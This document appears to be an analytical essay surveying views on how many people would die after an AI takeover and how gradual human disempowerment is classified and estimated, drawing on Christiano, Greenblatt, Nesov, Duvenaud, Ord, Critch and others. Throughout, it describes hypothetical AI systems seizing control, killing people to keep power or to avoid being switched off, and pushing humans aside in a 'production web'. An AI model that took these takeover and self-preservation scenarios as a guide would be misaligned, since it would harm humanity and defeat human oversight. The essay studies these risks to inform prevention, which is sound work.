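Christiano still thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. He thinks the most likely cause is war or rivalry between AI systems, because a delay that hardly matters to a single dominant AI can ruin one that is competing with others.

Suppose two AI systems start at the same size and each doubles its industry every month. One stops growing for a month to make its factories safe for humans, so the other is twice its size when they start dividing up space. If each gets a share in proportion to its size, the one that stopped gets a third instead of half, losing a third of what it would have had. With no rival, it would have lost one part in 144 billion. The two could avoid this by both agreeing to spare Earth, but they would have to trust each other.

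Weak AI systems might also kill people whom strong ones could ignore, either to carry out threats meant to make governments back down or because they see no safer way to stay in power. Soares adds that surviving humans could build a rival superintelligence, and asks why an AI would leave "clever antagonists" behind it. Christiano replies that an advanced civilisation could make humans harmless using far less than a trillionth of its resources. His reply holds for an AI that is already secure, but one still fighting for control may be unable to do this.

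Ryan Greenblatt combines these possibilities in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he describes as speculative and low-effort. If misaligned AI systems take over, he expects about half of all people to die and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%.

Greenblatt attributes most of the extinction risk, 15 percentage points, to industrial expansion, which would kill everyone if no AI had a reason to prevent it. He thinks there is an 85% chance that AI would be at least slightly motivated to keep humans alive, and about a 20% chance that slight motivation would fail to save them. That gives roughly a 70% chance that AI has this motivation and that it is enough (0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 0.7). Another 4 points come from AI systems that actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, and about 5 from the takeover itself. In the 75% of cases without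 extinction, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly a quarter of humanity to the expected deaths across all cases.

An AI with a slight motivation to keep humans might still not do so if it is impatient, so that a month's delay matters greatly to it, or if rival AIs cannot agree to slow down. Greenblatt also mentions that an AI might never get round to it, just as people and organisations hardly ever pursue very minor goals unrelated to what they are already doing, even when those goals need very few resources.

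A reader of Greenblatt's post who followed the same reasoning put the chance of even slight concern for humans at no more than 10–15%. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with that figure lowers the chance that concern exists and is enough from 70% to about 10%. The two could therefore agree on the cost of keeping humans and still reach opposite conclusions about whether people survive.

The reader argues that an AI would have lasting concern for humans only if alignment went very well, and that an AI so well aligned would not have taken over. This assumes that alignment either succeeds or fails completely. If it partly succeeded, the result could be an AI that takes power but still cares somewhat about people. Nobody knows how common such AIs would be.

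### Trade and trust

An AI with no concern for humans might still keep them if somebody else would reward it for doing so. Greenblatt suggests that it might later meet aliens who wanted humans to have survived. He also considers acausal trade, a bargain between parties who cannot communicate but act on predictions of each other. In Christiano's example, people who had kept control of their own AI could simulate other AIs that believed they had defeated humanity, and reward those that treated humans well. A real AI that could not rule out being in such a simulation might spare people as a precaution.

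Soares thinks these hopes are confused, and the sceptical reader assigns a probability of about 1% to deals with humans in parallel histories and 5–10% to deals with aliens. Greenblatt concedes that these mechanisms would work only if the AI cared about at least one of them. They depend on disputed theories of decision-making and on beings that may not exist, so they add little confidence that humans would be kept.

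*Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to a future AI, gives practical reasons for keeping humans. It argues that the AI will know much more later, so it should avoid actions that are hard to undo. The AI might be able to bring humans back, but this would probably take a lot of resources, and humans would trust it less afterwards. The letter acknowledges that preserving the biosphere ties up resources the AI could use for other things, but suggests that this may be a smaller loss than destroying and restoring it.

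This argument gives a stronger reason to preserve information about people than to keep them alive. Nesov points out that a very stingy superintelligence could let everyone die and rebuild humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. Greenblatt says that keeping people as uploads (digital copies of their brains) might use only about a trillionth of its resources, but he counts uploading as death if the person would not agree to it on reflection.

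AI systems have a more self-interested reason to spare existing people, which is to set a precedent. A system that expects more capable successors would be safer under a rule that the strong leave weaker minds what they already have. If the system breaks that rule with humans, it can hardly appeal to the rule later. But this reason applies only to a system that fears its successors, so a dominant AI that could control whatever it built next would not need the rule.

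### Humans on a reserve

Nature reserves show that powerful beings sometimes set aside land for weaker ones that can't pay for it. Governments protect roughly a sixth of the world's land, far more than a billionth. However, they often choose places that are too steep, dry or remote to farm, and many species die out anyway. People are most generous to wildlife where land has few other uses. If machines behaved the same way, the danger to humans would be greatest while machines still shared Earth with them, and would fall once machines had plenty of room elsewhere.

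Nesov argues that if AI development continues on its current course, humanity will most likely survive but permanently hold only a tiny share of resources. He assumes that AI trained on human writing will have at least minimal regard for humanity. Humans would probably not let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were safe and took almost no resources, and he expects advanced AI to treat us similarly. Advanced AI would also have no use for human labour or bodies, so it would have no motive to exploit people as farmers exploit animals.

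Nesov expects that people would live well if such an AI kept humanity. A superintelligence could easily provide good medicine, housing and government, and the only real limit would be how much matter and energy it gave them. That allotment would be permanent, because the AI would already have claimed the rest. He puts the chance of extinction at around 20% and the chance that humanity gets a significant share of the reachable universe at about 2%.

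Readers objected that humans have a poor record with endangered species and indigenous peoples. Nesov accepts that his argument fails if AI has no regard for humanity, because someone must be willing to spend even the few resources that keeping humans would take. He also considers the transition dangerous, because people could die before the machines were secure enough to spare those resources. His forecast is therefore close to Christiano's argument about slight concern, but he adds that slight concern would also leave humanity with a very small share of resources.

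### The moral charge of waste

An AI or a government could also remove people because it cared more about other beings. In Duvenaud's example, a family and perhaps a few others live contentedly on an acre. The government comes to see them as "criminally decadent", on the grounds that these ten or so people benefit only themselves, and that the millions of digital minds that might use the same resources would be more sympathetic and morally better.

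The charge is persuasive only if digital minds have experiences that can go well or badly. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would necessarily be conscious in the ways that matter (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?"). If digital minds felt nothing, clearing the acre would make ten people worse off without benefiting anyone.

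The argument also works only if a million copies of one contented mind count for about a million times as much as one, and if creating new minds matters as much as keeping existing people alive. Many people reject the second condition because they think someone who already exists can be wronged in a way that someone who was never created cannot. They would refuse to take the family's home to make room for new minds, just as they would refuse to kill a childless couple to make room for a larger family.

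Finally, the minds would have to need that particular acre. Its sunlight could not power millions of them unless they were far more efficient than brains, and operators who needed electricity from elsewhere could probably put the computers there instead. Even if the site were irreplaceable, they could move the family to a flat. If people use too much land, that is a reason to give them less, but concluding that they should have none requires a far more extreme premise.

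Solar panels that converted 20% of the sunlight reaching Earth could run about 1.7 quadrillion minds on 20 W each, or over 200,000 for every living person. Someone who accepts all the moral premises and adds up welfare across minds would count leaving Earth to humans as a loss of 1.7 quadrillion lives. That loss is the same however many minds the machines run elsewhere, so it would not reassure that person to learn that Earth gets only half a billionth of the Sun's light.

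But the same reasoning would threaten the digital minds. If resources belong to whoever can get the most welfare out of them, the first million minds on the acre would have to give it up as soon as engineers designed minds that needed half the power. Their replacements could later be displaced in the same way. Digital minds that wanted to go on existing would have reason to reject the principle, even though it had once favoured them.

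Duvenaud himself answers that "we decide what is morally deserving". He would find it very surprising if the best possible world required everyone now alive to die or have a terrible time. He therefore thinks people can postpone the philosophical question and ensure that something like existing humans get to decide the future. They might fill most of the universe with digital minds and keep Earth as a nature reserve. He fears that competition would otherwise favour "locust-like beings" that grow for growth's sake, an outcome nobody would have chosen.

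Wiblin objects that some things may be good whatever anyone believes. If so, machines might pursue them after humans had lost control, and the result might be good even if no human endorsed it. The preferences of conscious machines might also count for something. Duvenaud agrees that this is possible in principle but calls it a "weird corner case", because if humans have died, something else has probably gone badly wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly would welcome new minds that surpass humanity one day, but say that killing everyone who stands in the way of a vision of the future is how a supervillain behaves.

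Duvenaud's answer is good advice for people who still have control, but it would not protect them once they lost it. If moral worth depends on the minds of those who judge it, a machine government can judge by its own values, and he cannot say it is mistaken. What happened to the family on the acre would then depend on what the government cared about. A government that cared only about maximising total welfare might clear the acre just as an indifferent one would. One that cared even slightly about the people already living there would have a reason to leave them alone.

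## How the long-term risk literature classifies and rates these outcomes

After advanced AI, humans might keep their land and live in luxury but never again influence anything beyond it. What they would lose in that case is less obvious than if their land were taken. Some writers on long-term risk would put this outcome in the same category as extinction, while others can imagine it as a kind of utopia.

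### How a comfortable life can count as a catastrophe

*The Precipice* (Ord 2020) defines existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". On this definition, an existential catastrophe need not hurt anyone when it happens. Suppose a girl inherits an estate, and her guardian irrevocably signs it over to a stranger in return for an allowance that will keep her comfortable for life. She may never go without anything, but she has lost nearly everything she could have done with the estate.

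Humanity could lose its potential through extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, or what Ord calls an unrecoverable dystopia. In such a dystopia, civilisation survives but is stuck in a terrible form with "little or no value".

Nick Bostrom, also a philosopher, proposed four classes of existential catastrophe in 2013. They are defined by whether and how humanity reaches technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the highest achievable. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches maturity. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity in a way that is irreparably bad. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later ruins them permanently. The table applies both sets of classes to four ways humans might fare after advanced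 AI.

| Outcome | Bostrom's class | Ord's class | How humans figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priced out of land and energy, then extinct | Human extinction | Extinction | A cost |
| Comfortable, with a tiny share of resources | Flawed realisation, unless machines use the rest well | Dystopia, if "little value" means little compared with what was possible | A cost small enough to bear |
| Rich but without influence | Flawed realisation, unless machines use their influence well | Dystopia, on the same condition | An obstacle to fast decisions, then an irrelevance |
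| Willingly retired, with control retained | None | None | Irrelevant to production, but in charge |

Whether human extinction is an existential catastrophe depends on whose potential the definition covers. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, notes that Bostrom's definition covers all "Earth-originating intelligent life", whereas hers covers only humanity. Machines that outlived us and had minds that mattered would fall under Bostrom's definition, so someone who applied it literally might not classify our extinction as an existential catastrophe, provided that the machines went on to live well.

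People with a tiny share of resources might lack nothing. If humanity kept the Sun and machines took every other star within reach, people would hold about one part in 4 × 10²⁰ of the total. Divided among eight billion people, the Sun's output would still provide about 20 trillion times today's energy supply per person. They would be vastly richer than people are today but would have lost almost everything humanity might have had.

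The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, makes the same comparison in its entry on dystopia. Suppose everyone permanently enjoyed the quality of life of the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries. Classical utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, might call this a dystopia because a world designed to produce good experiences could contain vastly more of them. Most people would find that use of the word strange. They can accept that such a world has lost potential without agreeing that it has "little or no value".

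If humans stopped working and let AI systems run everything, but kept the ability to replace those systems, they would not have suffered a catastrophe in either philosopher's sense, because they could change their minds. If they later forgot how to use that ability and lost it, their case would move into the third row of the table, or into subsequent ruination if civilisation had already matured under their control.

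Ord also divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. One type is the undesired dystopia, which, according to the EA Forum, nobody wants but no individual can leave. The blogger Scott Alexander imagines a society with two rules: everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. Everyone hates the system but obeys for fear of the others. Competition could trap banks in a similar way if they would all rather keep human loan approvers but none can afford to do so alone.

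In an enforced dystopia, some people want the system and impose it on the rest, as in the repressive states that Duvenaud expects when governments no longer need their citizens. In a desired dystopia, most inhabitants want the system. Bostrom's example is a society that has gradually outsourced everything to digital minds that turn out not to be conscious. These minds might insist that their lives were worth living, but they would experience nothing. People who had grown attached to AI companions and advisers might similarly welcome losing influence, so something could have gone wrong even if they were content.

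### Sudden and gradual causes

Existential catastrophes also differ in how they come about. Kasirzadeh argues that most writing on AI assumes a decisive catastrophe, an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In a thought experiment Bostrom popularised, an AI system with the goal of making paperclips kills people so that they can't switch it off, or turns their bodies into paperclips. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook credits Marvin Minsky with a similar example, in which a system takes over Earth's resources to build supercomputers that can prove a mathematical conjecture. Such systems could achieve their goals more easily without humans, who might switch them off and who use resources the systems could use instead.

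Kasirzadeh contrasts this with an accumulative catastrophe, in which AI causes many smaller harms that weaken society until a shock that a healthier society could have absorbed sets off an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which many minor emissions add up to a major problem. In her scenario, set in 2040, fabricated content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, and hackers have turned household devices into networks that attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and hardly any new ones have replaced them. Some of the harms reinforce themselves. For example, when a government watches its citizens more closely, they resist, and it responds with more surveillance.

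People in this scenario are mainly casualties of the collapse. Automation makes many of them irrelevant to production, but nobody removes them for being slow or expensive to support, and the collapse would also hurt the owners of the machines. Ord would class the outcome as an unrecoverable collapse, and Bostrom as permanent stagnation. Kulveit and colleagues' gradual disempowerment is equally slow, but it doesn't need a final shock, and civilisation can keep growing after humans have lost their influence over it.

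The field has considered gradual catastrophes for decades. Kulveit and colleagues note that Bostrom wrote in 2002 about an existential risk in which evolutionary development erodes humanity's potential or core values over a relatively long time. Kasirzadeh also grants that a growing number of researchers do not assume a decisive event. She mainly adds an account of how ordinary social harms, such as disinformation and unemployment, could combine into an existential one.

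In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a different slow route, the "production web". Kulveit and colleagues quote a later version by Critch and Russell. In this scenario, competition pushes companies to automate their own work, and then to prefer trading partners that have done the same. Suppose an automated firm needs an hour to agree a contract, while a firm with human managers needs 24 hours. If a product requires ten contracts in sequence, ten automated firms can agree them in ten hours. Replacing one of them with the human-run firm raises the total to 33 hours, so the other nine have a good reason to leave it out.

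The automated companies at first find humans an obstacle, because dealing with them is slow. Eventually the companies supply only each other and no longer need people as workers or customers. They then have, in Critch and Russell's words, "no production- or consumption-driven incentive to protect human well-being", and they gradually use up the resources that people need.

In 2024 Critch listed pollution, resource depletion and armed conflict as ways in which a gradual loss of control could end in extinction. These could kill people who would have survived Moravec's scenario, in which machines bid up the price of land. A family that owns its land can refuse to sell it to a data-centre operator, but ownership gives it much less protection from pollution or war.

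The difference between gradual and decisive catastrophes depends partly on when we date the catastrophe. A gradual process can pass a point after which nobody can reverse it, even if nobody notices at the time. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord's statement that an existential catastrophe must be a single decisive event, "the point where we failed". This appears to exclude gradual processes, but the point of no return could count as that event.

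Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, distinguishes the point of no return from human extinction. He quotes a researcher known as Davidad, who expected humans to lose control irrecoverably within one to five years but to go extinct only within 10 to 20, because robotics is difficult. Mowshowitz finds this timing plausible. He allows that the point of no return might be more of a continuum than a moment and might already have passed unnoticed, which makes forecasts of it very hard to test.

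### What the estimates measure

Duvenaud told Wiblin that he puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70% to 80%. The summary published with the interview describes doom as the destruction of much of what humanity values, but Duvenaud means a world in which he can see that "almost everything that I value has been destroyed". People in that world might not literally be dead, but might exist, for example, as poor-quality digital copies that nobody ever runs.

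Wiblin asked Duvenaud how he divided the probability between sudden and gradual disempowerment, and Duvenaud answered with a single total. A split would be hard to make because he thinks the most likely future contains both. He expects humanity to lose some of its power gradually and then to fail at alignment or suffer a much faster takeover. Suppose people hand AI systems control of the army, the banks and the power grid over ten years, and the systems then use that control against them within a week. A forecaster could reasonably count this as either kind of disempowerment.

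In a 2024 essay that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch gives a separate figure for the gradual route, based on personal judgment rather than a model. He wrote that humanity faces "an additional 50% chance" of gradually ceding control of Earth to AGI in a way that leads to extinction. He placed 80% of that probability, or 40 percentage points, between 2030 and 2040, with the last humans dying between 2040 and 2050. Critch expects enough industries to be automated to sustain an economy without people. His claim is bolder than Duvenaud's because it requires everyone to die and leaves only 50% for every other future.

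Mowshowitz describes gradual disempowerment as the baseline even if researchers solve alignment, in the sense that each AI obeys its user and developer. He gives no numerical estimate. In what he calls Phase 1, humanity has to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse. In Phase 2, it has to keep control of the future even though AI is more capable and competitive in essentially every domain. He thinks competition makes people lose Phase 2 by default, and that they are then unlikely to survive for long.

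The overall probability of gradual disempowerment can be much lower than a conditional forecast like this, because humanity may not get through Phase 1. Suppose two people both think gradual disempowerment is 80% likely if humanity gets through. The overall probability is 8% for the one who gives humanity a 10% chance of getting that far, and 72% for the one who gives it a 90% chance. Someone can therefore think gradual disempowerment is unlikely because they expect something worse to happen first.

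The 80,000 Hours problem profile gives no probability either. It calls the problem potentially very important and wants more people to work on clarifying it, but says gradual disempowerment is hard to separate from the risk of power-seeking AI and from questions about the moral status of digital minds. Duvenaud thinks the world invests far too little in preventing sudden loss of control, but considers research on keeping whole societies aligned relatively even more neglected, though much harder to make progress on. He has worked on both problems. Jay Chooi, whose company Robocurve tracks what AI-driven robots can do, told CBS News that gradual disempowerment is at the very top of his list, and he considers it just as worrying as engineered pandemics or more destructive cyberattacks.

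In 2023 the research project AI Impacts asked thousands of AI researchers for the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%. The question covered both sudden takeover and slow loss of influence, and both extinction and survival under machine rule, so the answer doesn't show how likely respondents thought gradual disempowerment was. Respondents also had to decide for themselves whether a rich humanity without influence would count as severely disempowered.

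| Source | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Duvenaud | Destruction of almost everything he values by 2100, whether sudden or gradual | 70–80% |
| Critch | Gradual loss of control that ends in extinction | 50%, in addition to other routes |
| Mowshowitz | Gradual disempowerment, if alignment succeeds and nothing worse happens first | The default, with long survival unlikely |
| Nesov | Extinction, if AI development continues on its current course | About 20% |
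| Nesov | Humanity gets a significant share of the reachable universe | About 2% |
| Greenblatt | Extinction, if misaligned AI systems take over | About 25% |
| AI Impacts survey | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% (median) |
| 80,000 Hours | Various gradual disempowerment scenarios | Very uncertain, no figure |

These figures can't be averaged into a consensus. Nesov's two figures leave about a 78% chance that humanity survives with only a small share. Duvenaud might count much of that 78% as doom, depending on what the machines did with the rest, while Critch's estimate would exclude all of it because people would still be alive. Ord's older estimate is much lower. According to an opinion article in the Khaleej Times, he puts the chance that humanity falls prey to unaligned AI in the next 100 years at one in ten. That estimate leaves out gradual disempowerment,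 which could happen even if every AI system did what its users wanted.

### How much the estimates depend on values

Duvenaud's estimate would fall to 5% or 10% if he thought the future would be valuable whichever beings won an open competition. Wiblin asked him to suppose that a dynamic world full of intelligent beings was good, even if he found their activities unattractive. Duvenaud would then mainly fear a stable ruler with mostly mistaken values, who could stop the competition. His forecast of what will happen is the same in both cases, so the drop of 60 to 75 percentage points comes entirely from the change in values.

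He gives the higher figure because he thinks competition has always forced living things to evolve into something unrecognisable or die, and he expects the same to happen to humans. He concedes a small chance that their successors would be amazing beings with wonderful lives, which he would find "really cool". But he calls himself parochial, and if he, his family and most other people died, he would consider that bad enough to almost call it doom, whatever came afterwards.

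Others find this too narrow. Mowshowitz writes that succession, in which AI systems inherit the future from humans, does not automatically mean doom. But he thinks a good succession would be extremely hard to arrange, and especially unlikely if people lost control by accident. 80,000 Hours also accepts that humanity might one day choose to leave the future to AI systems it regards as worthy descendants, but worries that people might give up control unintentionally, perhaps to systems that have no conscious experiences. Kulveit and colleagues recall Bostrom's phrase "Disneyland with no children" for a civilisation that keeps growing without conscious beings.

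Such an empty civilisation would be catastrophic on most theories of value, but not all. Supporters of suffering-focused ethics, who give priority to preventing suffering, might prefer it to a crowded universe in which some beings suffer terribly. A classical utilitarian would see an immense loss of happiness, but might be content if the machines were conscious and happy. Someone who wanted humans in particular to have a future would still object.

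Human control may also matter in itself. Suppose benevolent AI systems gave people exactly the lives they would have chosen, forever. Someone who values control only for what it achieves would see no loss, but someone who thinks humanity should make its own decisions would, just as an adult would lose something if a kind and infallible guardian ran her life. Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* describes humanity as "currently in control of its own fate", unlike chimpanzees or blackbirds. Chimpanzees in a well-run sanctuary may live better than those in the wild, but they depend on humans to keep it open.

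Even people who don't value control in itself have a reason to keep it, because it is also insurance against AI rulers turning harmful. If the chance that benevolent AI rulers turn harmful is only 1% in any given century, the chance that they remain benevolent for 10,000 years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Each failure is temporary if people can replace the rulers, but otherwise the first may last forever. On this view, a comfortable loss of control is dangerous because of what could follow, and the danger depends on how reliable the AI systems are.

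That argument and the philosophers' definitions both assume that the loss of power is permanent, but such losses are often reversed. England restored its monarchy in 1660, eleven years after abolishing it. Gradual disempowerment would be harder to reverse if the people trying to regain control had no labour to withhold and did not understand the systems they wanted to control. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a handover of control to AI, voluntary or not, as a possible "lock-in" moment, after which a distribution of power may become effectively permanent. A voluntary handover that began as the harmless retirement in the last row of the classification table might therefore become an irreversible loss of power.

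Giving so much weight to permanence has uncomfortable results. The critic in the Khaleej Times imagines that humanity could make extinction much less likely by enslaving most people for several centuries. As the critic reads him, Ord would have to choose this because it would preserve humanity's chance to flourish later. But a world in which everybody lived well and could never regain control might count as an existential catastrophe, although almost anyone would rather live there than in the enslaved one. This is a reason not to treat "existential catastrophe" as a general measure of how bad an outcome is. Someone can accept that comfortable disempowerment meets the definition and still think centuries of slavery would be worse.

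### Objections to the probability and objections to the verdict

How likely gradual disempowerment is and how bad it would be are separate questions. 80,000 Hours lists four reasons for doubting that the problem is pressing, which cover both. Two concern probability. If humanity avoids the other risks, advanced AI may help it deal with this one, and AI systems that are not scheming against people may be very unlikely to contribute to an existential catastrophe. Another concerns severity. Gradual disempowerment might not be a catastrophe, because the resulting future could be good or nearly as good as the alternatives.

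The remaining reason is that there may be no good solutions. A lack of solutions would affect whether someone should spend a career on the problem, but not how likely or how bad it is, just as an asteroid strike would be a catastrophe even if nobody could prevent it.

The hope that AI will help is close to Davidson's argument that truthful AI advisers would warn people in time. Mowshowitz partly accepts it. He writes that if researchers have solved alignment, asking an aligned AI that is smarter than people how to prevent disempowerment "could work". But he worries that people might take irreversible steps before they ask, such as making very powerful AI systems available to everyone. Jedlička criticizes gradual scenarios for leaving out collective resistance, which is likewise an objection to their probability and does not deny that the outcome would be bad.

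Mowshowitz quotes at length from the economist Tyler Cowen's response to the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. Cowen raises both kinds of objection. On probability, he argues that one individual already has almost no bargaining power against a society united against her, yet societies rarely unite to exploit people this way. He expects AI systems to be similarly divided. American and Chinese systems, for example, seem unlikely to collude much, so he thinks lasting checks and balances are the more likely result.

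Mowshowitz answers that the paper never assumed collusion, since competition alone could push people aside. He adds that monkeys survive because many humans want them to, not because of checks and balances among humans. This is a good reply to the claim that division among AI systems would protect people by itself, but it leaves open whether some of those systems would want to protect people, as Christiano and Nesov expect.

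Cowen also asks when humans were ever in control. This challenges the verdict, because people can't lose control they never had. Nobody planned the Industrial Revolution, and no single person or institution has ever directed the world economy. Mowshowitz replies that human preferences and decisions have still been the main influence on events, although some people's counted for much more than others'. On this account, humanity stands to lose its ability to make failing institutions change, which is much less than a shared plan for the future but still worth having.

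Disagreements about how likely disempowerment is and how bad it would be can cancel out. Suppose one person puts an 80% chance on comfortable but permanent disempowerment and considers it a tenth as bad as extinction. Another puts an 8% chance on it and considers it just as bad as extinction. Both expect the same loss, equivalent to an 8% chance of extinction, and might give the problem the same priority. If governments then proved able to keep people in charge of automated economies, both would have reason to lower their probabilities, but that evidence would not help them agree on how bad disempowerment would be.
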